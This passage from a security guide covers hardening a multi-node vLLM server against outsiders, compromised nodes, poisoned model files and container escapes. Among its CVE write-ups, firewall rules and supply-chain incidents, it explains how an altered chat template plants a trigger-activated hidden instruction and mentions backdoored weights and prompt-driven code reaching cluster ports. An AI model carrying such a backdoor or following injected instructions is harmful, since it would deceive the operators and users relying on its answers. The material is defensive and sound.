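Ray is designed to run the Python that users submit, so a stranger can run code on it without exploiting a flaw. Under Ray's security model, anyone who can connect to a cluster can run any code on any of its nodes. vLLM therefore treats a whole Ray cluster as a single trust domain and doesn't protect one part from another.

When vLLM uses its current Ray executor across several nodes, it copies the main process's environment variables to the workers on the other nodes. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and operators often put passwords and access tokens in them. vLLM copies all of them except a few that are specific to each worker and any that the operator has excluded, and it doesn't overwrite variables that a worker already has.

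If the example firm put its cloud storage key only on the node that runs the API server, vLLM would still copy the key to the workers on the second node. Another program running there under the same operating-system user could then read it. vLLM also appears to copy `VLLM_API_KEY` this way.

vLLM argues that blocking the copies would not create a real security boundary, since anyone with access to Ray can already run code on the workers. That is true of an attacker who comes in through Ray. But an attacker might instead break into a monitoring program on the second node, and without the copied key they would get much less. Operators can exclude variables by listing their names in `~/.config/vllm/ray_non_carry_over_env_vars.json`:

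```json
["HF_TOKEN", "AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY", "AWS_SESSION_TOKEN", "VLLM_API_KEY"]
```

The list has the same weakness as vLLM's list of guarded paths, because a new secret stays unprotected until somebody adds it. Storing secrets outside the environment, for example in a file that only the main process can read, avoids this.

Restricting Ray to the local machine does not always protect it. CVE-2025-62593 let a malicious website use DNS rebinding to send requests to a developer's local Ray service through their browser. Ray rejected requests whose User-Agent header, which identifies the client software, began with "Mozilla" in order to block browsers, but attackers could bypass that check in Firefox and Safari. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw in August 2026, nine months after its disclosure,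 and that CISA gave US federal agencies three days to fix it. Ray 2.52.0 fixes the flaw. It mainly affects developers' machines, but these may hold credentials for the production cluster.

### Which controls stop an outsider, and which stop a neighbour?

An outsider here is someone on the internal network whose machine isn't part of the cluster. A compromised neighbour is a node in the cluster that an attacker has taken over, along with its address, certificates and keys.

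| Control | Outsider | Compromised neighbour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Blocks access | No effect | Anyone who gets onto the network can read the traffic |
| Binding to one private address | Blocks access from other networks | No effect | Some components may listen everywhere anyway |
| Firewall that admits only the cluster's addresses | Blocks most access | No effect on ports the nodes need | An attacker on the same local network may fake an address |
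| Mutual TLS or IPsec, which encrypts traffic between machines | Blocks access and eavesdropping | No effect | Needs software outside vLLM |
| Message authentication | Blocks forged messages | No effect if all nodes share the key | Does not hide the contents |
| Safer message format | Blocks code execution through pickle | Blocks code execution through pickle | Does not stop reading, false data or other flaws |

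NVIDIA chose message authentication for TensorRT-LLM. The sender attaches a code that only someone with the secret key can compute, and the receiver must check it before unpickling anything. This blocks messages from anyone without the key, but a compromised node has the key and can sign hostile messages.

Only the safer format stops a neighbour from using pickle to spread through the cluster. Operators can't easily change the format themselves, so they need to upgrade to get it. Upgrading doesn't help in a Ray cluster, where any node may submit code, so the firm should not run experiments or other teams' jobs on the Ray cluster that serves its customers.

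For the example firm, a separate network for the two nodes and a firewall on each would stop most outsiders at little cost. Suppose the nodes have the addresses 10.9.0.1 and 10.9.0.2 on that network. The firm would set `VLLM_HOST_IP` to each node's own address and could use these nftables firewall rules on the first node:

```
table inet vllm {
    chain input {
        type filter hook input priority 0; policy drop;
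        iifname "lo" accept
        ct state established,related accept
        iifname "eth1" ip saddr 10.9.0.2 accept
        iifname "eth0" ip saddr PROXY_ADDRESS tcp dport 8000 accept
        iifname "eth0" ip saddr ADMIN_ADDRESS tcp dport 22 accept
    }
}
```

The rules let the second node connect on any port, because some internal ports are chosen at random. They let the proxy reach only vLLM's HTTP port and administrators reach only the remote login port, and they drop all other traffic. They are written for vLLM containers that share the host's network. Ports that Docker publishes for a container take a different route through the firewall and need their own rules.

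Fast GPU networks often use RDMA, which lets a network card read and write another machine's memory without going through the operating system. An ordinary host firewall or TLS proxy never handles that traffic, so the firm has to isolate it at the network switches. If a customer's contract requires encryption between machines, the firm would also need IPsec or mutual TLS, and for RDMA traffic probably network cards that can encrypt it.

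A tool that runs code written by the model can also put an attacker inside the cluster. vLLM's optional demo tools include a Python interpreter that runs in a Docker container, and vLLM warns that this container has no network isolation by default. A hostile prompt could make the model write code that connects to the torch.distributed ports. The firewall above would stop a container on Docker's default network from reaching its own host but not the second node, because Docker normally sends a container's outgoing traffic from the host's address. A firm that offers such tools should run them on machines with no route to the cluster's private network.

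## Can the model files, caches and packages be trusted?

The example firm's server loads the weights, several configuration files, a chat template, cached files from earlier runs and many Python packages before it answers its first request. People outside the firm made most of these. Someone who alters one of them may be able to run code on the GPU nodes or change the model's answers without connecting to the firm's network.

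### Why a weight file can run code

PyTorch adopted pickle as its format for saving models in 2018, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025). Pickle is as dangerous in a file as in a message between nodes, because Python carries out its instructions while reading it. An ordinary weight file uses these instructions to rebuild tensors, but a hostile one can call a function that runs system commands.

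A safetensors file contains a JSON header, which lists each tensor's name, data type, shape and position, followed by the tensors' raw numbers. It has no instructions to execute, so loading it can't run code unless the loading program has a bug.

Pickle files are still common, though. *PickleBall* (2025) found many among the most popular models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. PyTorch now opens them by default in a restricted mode that permits only listed functions, but some suppliers tell users to turn that mode off because their models need functions that aren't listed. The example firm can avoid the problem by starting vLLM with `--load-format safetensors`. By default, vLLM looks for safetensors files first but falls back to pickle if there are none.

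### Code that comes with the weights

A model repository can also contain Python files. If the loading software doesn't support a model's design, the model's makers can supply the missing code, and an `auto_map` entry in the configuration file specifies which code to load. That code may be in a different repository. This lets a stranger's code run on the server, so vLLM controls it with a setting, `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default.

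vLLM has run such code with the setting off in three separate flaws:

| Flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | The configuration code for one Nemotron model ran whatever `auto_map` pointed to | 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM loaded `auto_map` code at startup without checking the setting | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | The code for two model families had `trust_remote_code=True` written into it | 0.18.0 |

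GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) describes the earliest of these, in which an attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose configuration pointed to a malicious one. Reading every file in the downloaded repository would have revealed no malicious code. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) adds that the startup flaw ran the code before the server handled any request, so neither an API key nor a proxy would have prevented this.

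CVE-2026-27893 survived both earlier fixes because it was in different code. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) traces it to the files for Nemotron-VL and Kimi K2.5, which did not apply the operator's choice when they loaded parts of a model. Unlike the image-limit flaw in Nemotron-VL, this one can probably affect operators who run neither model, because the attacker supplies the repository, and its configuration determines which model code vLLM uses.

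All three attacks require the operator to load a repository that the attacker controls. That is unlikely for the example firm, which serves one well-known model, but it is a danger for a service that lets customers pick any model from the internet. Red Hat's vLLM 0.18.0 has all three fixes. Its preview image for TPUs uses version 0.13.0, which predates the last two fixes, so it lacks them unless Red Hat added them.

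Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports the same problem in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, where three CVEs let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

### Altered templates and weights

An attacker can also change what a model does without running their own code on the host. SGLang's unsandboxed templates let an attacker run Python, but even a properly sandboxed template determines what text the model reads.

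In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the chat templates in GGUF files, which store a model's weights, settings and template together. If the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase, the altered template put a hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produced the same text as the original template. They tested 18 models on four inference engines. With the trigger, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average, and without it they measured no loss. Hugging Face's automatic scans flagged none of the altered files.

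A filter that checks customers' messages can't catch this, because the template adds the instruction afterwards. Ordinary benchmarks would miss it too, unless a question contained the trigger. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that always inserts the hidden instruction and needs no training.

Comparing the template with the original publisher's copy is a much better check. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories, so most copies should match a known template exactly. The example firm can review the template once, save it separately and pass it to vLLM with `--chat-template`, which overrides the one that came with the model.

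Weights are harder to inspect. Somebody who controls the training data or edits the weights directly can plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The result is still a valid safetensors file containing only numbers. A hash shows whether anyone has changed the weights since the publisher released them, but it doesn't help if the publisher planted the backdoor. Testing can reveal a backdoor only if somebody tries the right trigger.

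### CVE-2026-7482: a file that claims to be longer than it is

A file without executable code can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the data-security company that found the flaw, describes how a GGUF file made Ollama leak the contents of its memory.

Ollama lets clients upload a model file and convert its numbers to a different precision. It calculated how many numbers to convert by multiplying the tensor dimensions given in the file, but didn't check that the file contained that many. An attacker could declare a very large tensor and supply only a little data, causing Ollama to read past the end of the data into adjacent memory and save the result as a new model. The attacker could then retrieve the leaked memory contents by telling Ollama to upload that model to a server of their choice.

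In Cyera's demonstration, three users were chatting with a model on the same server. The attacker's file declared a million two-byte numbers, enough to read up to about two megabytes. According to the technical report copied in GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the stolen data included users' prompts, system prompts and environment variables, which often contain API keys. Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program from reading outside its own data, but the conversion code used a Go feature that turns this protection off.

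Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama had a fix on 25 February. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists all versions before 0.17.1 as affected. Cyera's technical report, published on 2 May, dates the CVE to 1 May, while MITRE's record dates it to 4 May. By either date, the fix had been public for more than two months before most users had any reason to think it urgent. Cyera had warned Ollama about this on 26 February and suggested announcing the fix as a security update.

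Cyera and MITRE also disagree about who could reach a default installation. Cyera says Ollama listens on all network interfaces, whereas MITRE says it listens only on the local machine unless someone changes the address. The difference may come from Ollama's container image, which sets Ollama to listen on all interfaces. For servers that operators can't upgrade yet, MITRE recommends requiring a login for the create and push functions, and restricting outgoing traffic so that the server can't send out the stolen data.

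Version 0.17.1 may not fix every flaw in Ollama's conversion code. The website Borecraft notes a separate report of memory errors in the same code, CVE-2026-5757. CERT/CC knew of no patch for it in April, and neither CERT/CC nor Ollama has established whether the February fix covers it.

### Caches, adapters and plugins in vLLM

vLLM compiles parts of a model for the GPU it runs on and saves the results in a cache, by default under `~/.cache/vllm`, so that the next start is faster. vLLM's documentation warns that the server loads these files without checking their integrity, and that some are in formats that can run code. Anyone who can write to the directory may therefore be able to run code the next time vLLM starts.

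Each of the example firm's two nodes should have its own cache, which only the vLLM user can read or write. If the cache were on shared storage, an intruder on one node could plant a file for the other to load, and the firewall between them would not help. Changing `VLLM_CACHE_ROOT` moves most of the caches together. But if the operator turns compile caching off, Triton, which compiles some of the GPU code, goes back to its own directory at `~/.triton/cache`, which needs the same permissions.

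Hugging Face's Transformers library, which vLLM uses to load models, keeps its own cache of Python code from repositories. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) explains that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's custom text-generation code there before asking the user for permission. If the user refused, the code didn't run but stayed on the disk, and loading a trusted model later might pick it up. There was no patch on 1 September, so CERT/CC advised users to inspect or clear `~/.cache/huggingface/modules` from time to time.

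A hostile LoRA adapter can do the same harm as altered weights, and the vLLM project warns that loading one at runtime is not secure. If the insurer needs its own adapter, the firm can check the file and specify it at startup with `--lora-modules`, so it doesn't need the runtime loading endpoint.

vLLM loads endpoint plugins, which can replace core paths, only if the operator names them in `VLLM_PLUGINS`, but it loads its other kinds of plugin by default. If `VLLM_PLUGINS` is unset, vLLM loads every general plugin it finds among the installed packages, and does so in every worker process. A malicious package could therefore run code in the engine just by being installed and registering itself as a plugin. Setting `VLLM_PLUGINS` to an empty value prevents this on a server that needs no plugins.

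### How attackers compromised the LiteLLM package

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give their understanding of how it happened. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy, a security scanner, without specifying a version, so it picked up a compromised release. All the build steps shared one environment, which held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them.

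The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the source code on GitHub was clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malware. The malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, then encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.8 it ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, according to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware could spread through Kubernetes clusters. Hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion on GitHub while users were trying to find out what had happened.

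The accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes until the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes until quarantine (the total differs by a minute because of rounding). PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI quarantined the packages and timed each stage.

The two versions had more than 119,000 downloads in that period. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installs per minute, or about 258,000 in 152 minutes, so PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installs took the newest version automatically. Probably fewer than 119,000 machines were infected, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies.

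### Which controls prove origin, and which prove harmlessness?

None of the usual controls proves that a file is harmless.

| Control | What it proves about origin | What it proves about harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | The file is identical to the one the operator recorded | Nothing |
| Signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed this file | Nothing |
| Internal mirror | The file came from the firm's own store | Nothing, unless someone reviewed it first |
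| Malware scanner | Nothing | The scanner recognised no known danger |
| Read-only mount | Nothing | Nothing; it keeps a checked file unchanged |

A lock file with **pinned hashes** lists the version and hash of every package a program needs, and the installer refuses anything that doesn't match. A lock file would have kept existing LiteLLM users on their old version. `pip freeze` isn't a substitute, because it records versions without hashes. Models need pinning too. When `auto_map` loads code from another repository, pinning the model's repository doesn't pin that code.

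Pinning only delays the decision to trust a new version. PyPI suggests waiting before installing any new release, for example for three days, so that others have time to find malware in it. Three days would easily have been enough in the LiteLLM case. But the firm should exempt security updates from the delay, because the attack on LMDeploy came less than 13 hours after the main advisory.

**Signatures.** LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0. Dholakia and Jaff want customers to be able to detect a fake release even if attackers steal the publishing passwords. This works only if the signing key is stored separately from those passwords. In March's shared environment, the compromised scanner could have taken both. PyPI also recommends replacing long-lived passwords with Trusted Publishers, which uses short-lived tokens tied to a project's normal release process.

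A signature on a model should cover its configuration, template and code as well as its weights. Fogel and colleagues found that model sharing has no equivalent of the origin records used for other software, so many models come unsigned. The firm can still review a model and sign its own copy, and that signature would prove that each node is loading the reviewed copy.

An **internal mirror** is the firm's own store of approved models and packages. It gives the firm one place to check them, and the GPU nodes no longer need access to public sites. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops Hugging Face's software from downloading anything, which would have blocked the two-repository attack unless the malicious code was already in the cache. It would not have stopped code in the model's own folder from running.

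**Malware scanners.** Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, built 3,000 malicious pickle models and tested five tools on them, along with 3,000 popular models that they presumed harmless:

| Tool | Malicious models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 2,039 | 54 |
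| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling detected every malicious model, but it is of little use because it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones. ModelTracer did best by loading each model and monitoring what it did, which requires an isolated machine. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways for common AI libraries to load a pickle, and existing scanners missed 19 of them. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these.

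Both teams designed their files to avoid detection, so the results don't show how much real malware scanners miss. The result for PyTorch's restricted mode also looks worse than it is, because all 961 of its misses came from an attack in which the victim had already installed a package that replaced one of the permitted functions. Someone who can get a victim to install a malicious package can usually run code anyway. Scanners take little effort to run, so they are still worth using on any pickle file the firm can't avoid, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

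**Read-only mounts.** If the nodes can read the weights but not change them, an intruder on a node can't replace the model that loads at the next start. The shared storage has to enforce the read-only restriction, because an intruder with full rights on a node could remount it as writable. The account that adds new models should therefore exist only on the mirror. The compile cache needs its own writable directory, so making the model folder read-only does not protect it.

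For the example firm, the settings for loading would be:

```bash
HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 VLLM_PLUGINS="" \
vllm serve /models/reviewed \
  --load-format safetensors \
  --chat-template /models/reviewed/template.jinja
```

The launch command leaves out `--trust-remote-code`, and the deployment script should refuse to start the server if someone adds it. If a future model needs custom code, the firm should read that code and keep a fixed copy on the mirror, as it would for any other program it runs on the nodes.

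## If the server is taken over, what limits the damage and what records it?

If an attacker exploits a flaw like the one in video decoding to run code inside vLLM on one of the example firm's nodes, they gain all the access that vLLM has.

### What the attacker can reach

| Target | Why vLLM can reach it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | It processes them | Separate vLLM instances for sensitive customers |
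| Weights | It reads them from storage | Limits on outgoing traffic |
| Secrets in environment variables | Linux passes them to the process | Keeping secrets out of the environment |
| The cloud account | Programs on the node can ask the metadata service for credentials | A narrow cloud role |
| The GPU driver, and through it the host | Every GPU program sends commands to the driver | Prompt updates, or a virtual machine |
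| The second node | The two nodes exchange messages | Safer message formats and separate credentials |

Isolating the container does not limit the damage in the first row, because the attacker is already inside the process that handles the prompts. When Shi and colleagues made vLLM reply to Bob as if he were Alice, the data moved only within GPU memory.

Programs running under the same user can read one another's environment variables. The vLLM project suggests separate users or containers, which prevent this. It also suggests mounting `/proc`, where Linux shows information about running programs, with the option `hidepid=2`, but that option hides only other users' programs. Neither measure stops code inside vLLM from reading vLLM's own variables, so these should contain as few secrets as possible.

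### Ordinary container restrictions

A container gives a program its own view of the files and processes on a machine, but the program still uses the host's Linux kernel. Four common restrictions make it harder for an intruder to attack that kernel or stay on the machine, though GPU access weakens each of them a little.

vLLM can run as an unprivileged user because it doesn't need root, the Linux administrator account. An attacker without root can't change system files or the firewall. They can still send commands to the GPU driver, which runs inside the kernel, because ordinary GPU programs need that access.

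**Dropped capabilities.** Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, such as the right to reconfigure the network, and a container can run without any of them. GPU computation normally needs none, but some profiling tools need them, and RDMA may need permission to lock large areas of memory. Many launch commands include `--ipc=host` because vLLM's processes exchange data through shared memory and Docker's default allowance is too small. That flag exposes the host's shared memory to the container, whereas `--shm-size` enlarges the container's own.

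**A read-only filesystem** stops an intruder from replacing the programs on it. But vLLM has to write compiled GPU code and then load it, so at least one directory must allow both writing and execution. The firm can keep this directory in memory, so that anything an intruder leaves there disappears when the container stops, but vLLM then has to recompile the code at each start.

Programs request services from the kernel through system calls, and Docker's default filter blocks some of the riskier ones. GPU programs send nearly all their commands through one general-purpose call, `ioctl`. The filter can check the command's number but not the data the call points to, so it can't distinguish a normal GPU command from one that exploits a driver flaw.

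With these restrictions, the firm's launch command could begin like this:

```bash
docker run --gpus all --network host --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --tmpfs /cache:exec,uid=10001,mode=0700 \
  --shm-size 16g -e HOME=/cache -e USER=vllm \
  -e VLLM_CACHE_ROOT=/cache \
  -v /models/reviewed:/models/reviewed:ro
```

### Sandboxes and virtual machines

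gVisor is a sandbox that handles most of a program's system calls itself, so the program rarely touches the host's kernel. GPU commands are an exception. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, a component called nvproxy passes them to NVIDIA's driver on the host. The original design, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), explicitly did not aim to isolate GPU programs beyond what the driver and hardware already provide. gVisor is therefore useful against flaws in the rest of the kernel, but much less so against flaws in the GPU driver. It also supports only preselected driver versions, so an operator may have to wait for gVisor before installing a driver update.

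A virtual machine has its own kernel and can have its own GPU driver. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* explains how this works in its sandboxes, where the feature is still experimental. The host gives up the GPU and assigns it to the virtual machine, whose driver then controls the hardware directly. An attacker who exploits that driver takes over the virtual machine but still has to escape from it to reach the host. Nothing else can use the GPU, but this hardly affects the example firm, because vLLM already uses all eight GPUs on each node.

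### The escape through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to the host's GPUs. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 (severity score 9.0), that let a malicious container take over the host as root.

While a container is starting, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host. This helper inherited environment variables from the container image. Some variables tell Linux programs to load extra code, so an attacker could build an image that made the helper load code from inside the image and run it with the helper's root rights.

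Toolkit version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw, and operators who couldn't upgrade could turn off the vulnerable helper with `disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook`. Anyone who installs the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator should also check the GPU Operator's version. Wiz lists versions up to 25.3.1 as affected, while GCVE lists only those up to 25.3.0.

The container image carries the attack, so an intruder in a running vLLM container would first have to get the host to start an image they control. The flaw was most dangerous for cloud services that run customers' own containers on shared machines. The example firm's customers send only prompts, so pinning the vLLM image and restricting who can start containers would have protected it well.

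However, container escapes keep turning up in the toolkit. Wiz reported one in 2024, and Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, found a way around the fix for it. The bypass was in the code for CUDA forward compatibility, the feature later at fault in NVIDIAScape. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another flaw, which affects versions up to 1.19.0 and may let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Version 1.19.1 fixes it, and Red Hat offers no practical workaround. Wiz recommends at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine.

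vLLM's demo code-execution tool can undo much of this work. Its container uses the host's Docker network with no isolation by default, so vLLM warns that code in it may reach the metadata service as well as the internal network. To start these containers, vLLM also needs access to Docker's control socket, and anyone who can use that socket can normally start a container with full access to the host. An attacker inside vLLM could do the same.

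The tool is off unless the operator starts vLLM with `--tool-server demo`. Operators who want only the demo web browser can leave `code_interpreter` out of `VLLM_GPT_OSS_SYSTEM_TOOL_MCP_LABELS`.

### Cloud roles and outgoing traffic

An attacker inside vLLM can request an IMDSv2 token, so the cloud role itself has to be narrow. Sysdig notes that GPU machines often have broad roles covering model files, training data and sometimes other cloud accounts. The example firm's nodes need to read only one model folder. A separate program could fetch the weights before vLLM starts, so vLLM would need no cloud credentials.

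Egress filtering limits where an intruder can send stolen data. The firm could add this chain to the nftables rules it already uses on the first node:

```
chain output {
    type filter hook output priority 0; policy drop;
    oifname "lo" accept
    ct state established,related accept
    oifname "eth1" ip daddr 10.9.0.2 accept
    oifname "eth0" ip daddr MIRROR_ADDRESS tcp dport 443 accept
    oifname "eth0" ip daddr LOG_ADDRESS tcp dport 6514 accept
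    log prefix "egress-denied " drop
}
```

The node can now open connections only to the other node, the internal mirror and the log server. This also stops vLLM from fetching customers' images. The gateway can fetch them instead and put the data into the requests, but it must then check addresses as vLLM would have. An intruder with root on the host could delete the rules, so the cloud network or the switch should enforce them as well.

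The filter still has to let vLLM answer the proxy, and an attacker could hide stolen data in those answers. A speed cap on this traffic would help protect the model's weights because they are so large. If the two customers together receive 2,000 tokens per second, and each streamed token takes about 250 bytes with its wrapping, normal traffic is 4 megabits per second. A cap of 10 megabits per second would leave room for that traffic, but copying the 810 gigabytes of weights would take seven and a half days, compared with 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. An attacker who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need almost two days. The firm's weights are public anyway, but the delay would give a company with a private model time to notice. The cap wouldn't protect prompts or passwords, which are much smaller.

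### Sharing a GPU with other programs

If other programs run on the same GPU, a compromised server may be able to attack them, and they may be able to attack the server.

| Arrangement | How it separates programs | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Programs take turns on one GPU, and the driver gives each its own memory addresses | Reading and changing other programs' data |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | The hardware gives each partition fixed memory and computing units | Identifying another partition's model and estimating prompt lengths |
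| Whole GPU | No other program uses the GPU | Taking over the host from the GPU, on some workstation cards |

NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that time-slicing doesn't isolate memory or faults. One container can use up the memory that another needs, but it normally can't read the other's data because each program has its own page tables. These tables translate the program's addresses into physical locations in GPU memory.

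In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) broke that separation with Rowhammer, an attack that reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. They altered their own program's page tables and gained access to all of the GPU's memory. They then stole encryption keys and model weights from other programs, and eventually became root on the host. They needed only the right to run GPU programs, which an attacker inside vLLM has but a customer who just sends prompts does not.

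The test used an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error-correcting memory (ECC) turned off. Turning ECC on was sufficient protection until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented an attack that flips hundreds of times more bits. ECC can correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two without correcting them, but three can go undetected. With ECC on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour on average. It also gained root access, partly because the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds after detecting an error.

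According to OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which host memory a device can access. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the route to the host. That seems optimistic, because GPUBreach reached root with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA also recommends data-centre GPUs for systems that need more assurance. Both attacks were on cards with GDDR6 memory. The example firm's 80-gigabyte GPUs use a different type, HBM, on which neither team demonstrated an attack.

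MIG separates programs much better. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* describes each partition's memory and computing units as fully separate. But *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a leak between partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory, and a driver moves busy regions closer to the GPU. All partitions share the counters and the driver, so activity in one can delay moves in another.

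Measuring these delays let the researchers identify the language model running in another partition with roughly 90% accuracy. They also estimated its prompt length to within 4.6 tokens on average, but did not recover any text. Two cooperating programs could also use the counters to send each other about 8,500 bits per second. At that speed, sending a 256-bit key would take 30 milliseconds, and sending the firm's weights would take about 24 years. NVIDIA doesn't regard the leak as a security issue because it is so coarse. That is reasonable for most services, though a law firm might care about revealing prompt lengths.

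The example firm's model needs all sixteen GPUs, so assigning whole GPUs is the obvious choice. Doing so doesn't separate the law firm from the insurer, because both use the same vLLM instance.

### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from whoever runs the host. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys the host never has, and recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to GPU work. The hardware also signs a description of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation, so that a customer can check the description before sending any data.

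Confidential computing doesn't help against the attacker in this section. As *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains, the design trusts the virtual machine and gives it full control of the GPU. Someone who breaks into vLLM is already inside the protected area. The host's operator can't read the data but can still shut the service down. Confidential computing is therefore mainly useful to a firm that rents its GPUs from a provider it doesn't fully trust.

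The cost depends heavily on software. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured H100 GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the newer B200:

| Test | GPU | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned SGLang on four or eight GPUs | B200 | About 1.5–3% |
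| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified SGLang | B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, vLLM 0.22, eight requests at a time | B200 | 33% |

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, got the low figures they emphasise from a patched version of SGLang. In their vLLM test, encryption added about 12 microseconds each time the CPU gave the GPU a piece of work. This happened about 185 times per step, so a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds took 6.8. Larger batches spread this delay over more requests, and they expect the loss to fall towards 15% in production. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found that the penalty on H200 GPUs shrinks with larger batches and longer inputs. Asad and Grunseid didn't test models spread over several machines, so the example firm would need its own measurements.

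Attestation is also vulnerable to an operator with physical access to the hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that records traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the key that signs Intel's attestation reports. They could also run GPU programs without protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation check by using a report from a different computer. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, so customers still have to trust whoever controls the building.

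### Which customer sent a request?

After a break-in or a billing dispute, the firm has to find out who sent each request. vLLM can't identify the sender on its own because nginx replaces both customers' keys with vLLM's key. All requests therefore reach vLLM with the same key and appear to come from the same machine.

With separate customer keys, the log shows which customer sent a request, but not which person. If forty lawyers share their law firm's key, the law firm's own software has to record which lawyer sent each request. The example firm also knows its customers' keys, so a customer could claim that the example firm sent a request itself. If a contract requires stronger proof, the customer can sign each request with a private key that the example firm never has.

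| | nginx's log | vLLM's log |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Yes, from the key | No |
| Source address | The customer's | The proxy's |
| Duration and size of the response | Yes | Not in the basic access log |
| Request settings, such as the length limit | No | With `--enable-log-requests` |

A request identifier connects the two logs. nginx creates a random one for each request, and vLLM uses the identifier it finds in the `X-Request-Id` header. In the configuration below, `log_format` and `access_log` belong at the top level of nginx's HTTP configuration, and the new `proxy_set_header` line goes next to the existing one:

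```nginx
log_format llm '$time_iso8601 $request_id $tenant $remote_addr '
               '$status $request_length $bytes_sent $request_time';
access_log /var/log/nginx/llm.log llm;

proxy_set_header X-Request-Id $request_id;
```

The `proxy_set_header` line replaces any identifier the customer sends, so the insurer cannot reuse one of the law firm's identifiers and confuse the record. nginx writes each log line when the request ends, so an investigator can subtract the duration to find the start time and work out which requests overlapped. vLLM's logging options have changed between versions, so the firm should send a test request and check that the identifier appears in both logs.

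Comparing vLLM's log with nginx's can also reveal an intruder. If a request identifier appears in vLLM's log but not in nginx's, somebody probably bypassed the proxy.

### Should the firm store prompts?

For billing and most investigations, the firm can log each request's identifier, customer, source address, start and end times, token counts, model and adapter versions, settings and status code. It can also store a keyed hash of the prompt, a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute. If the insurer later presents a prompt and says the server answered it wrongly, the firm can check whether it received that prompt. An ordinary hash would be less private, because anyone who obtained the log could test guesses at the prompt, such as a standard contract with different client names.

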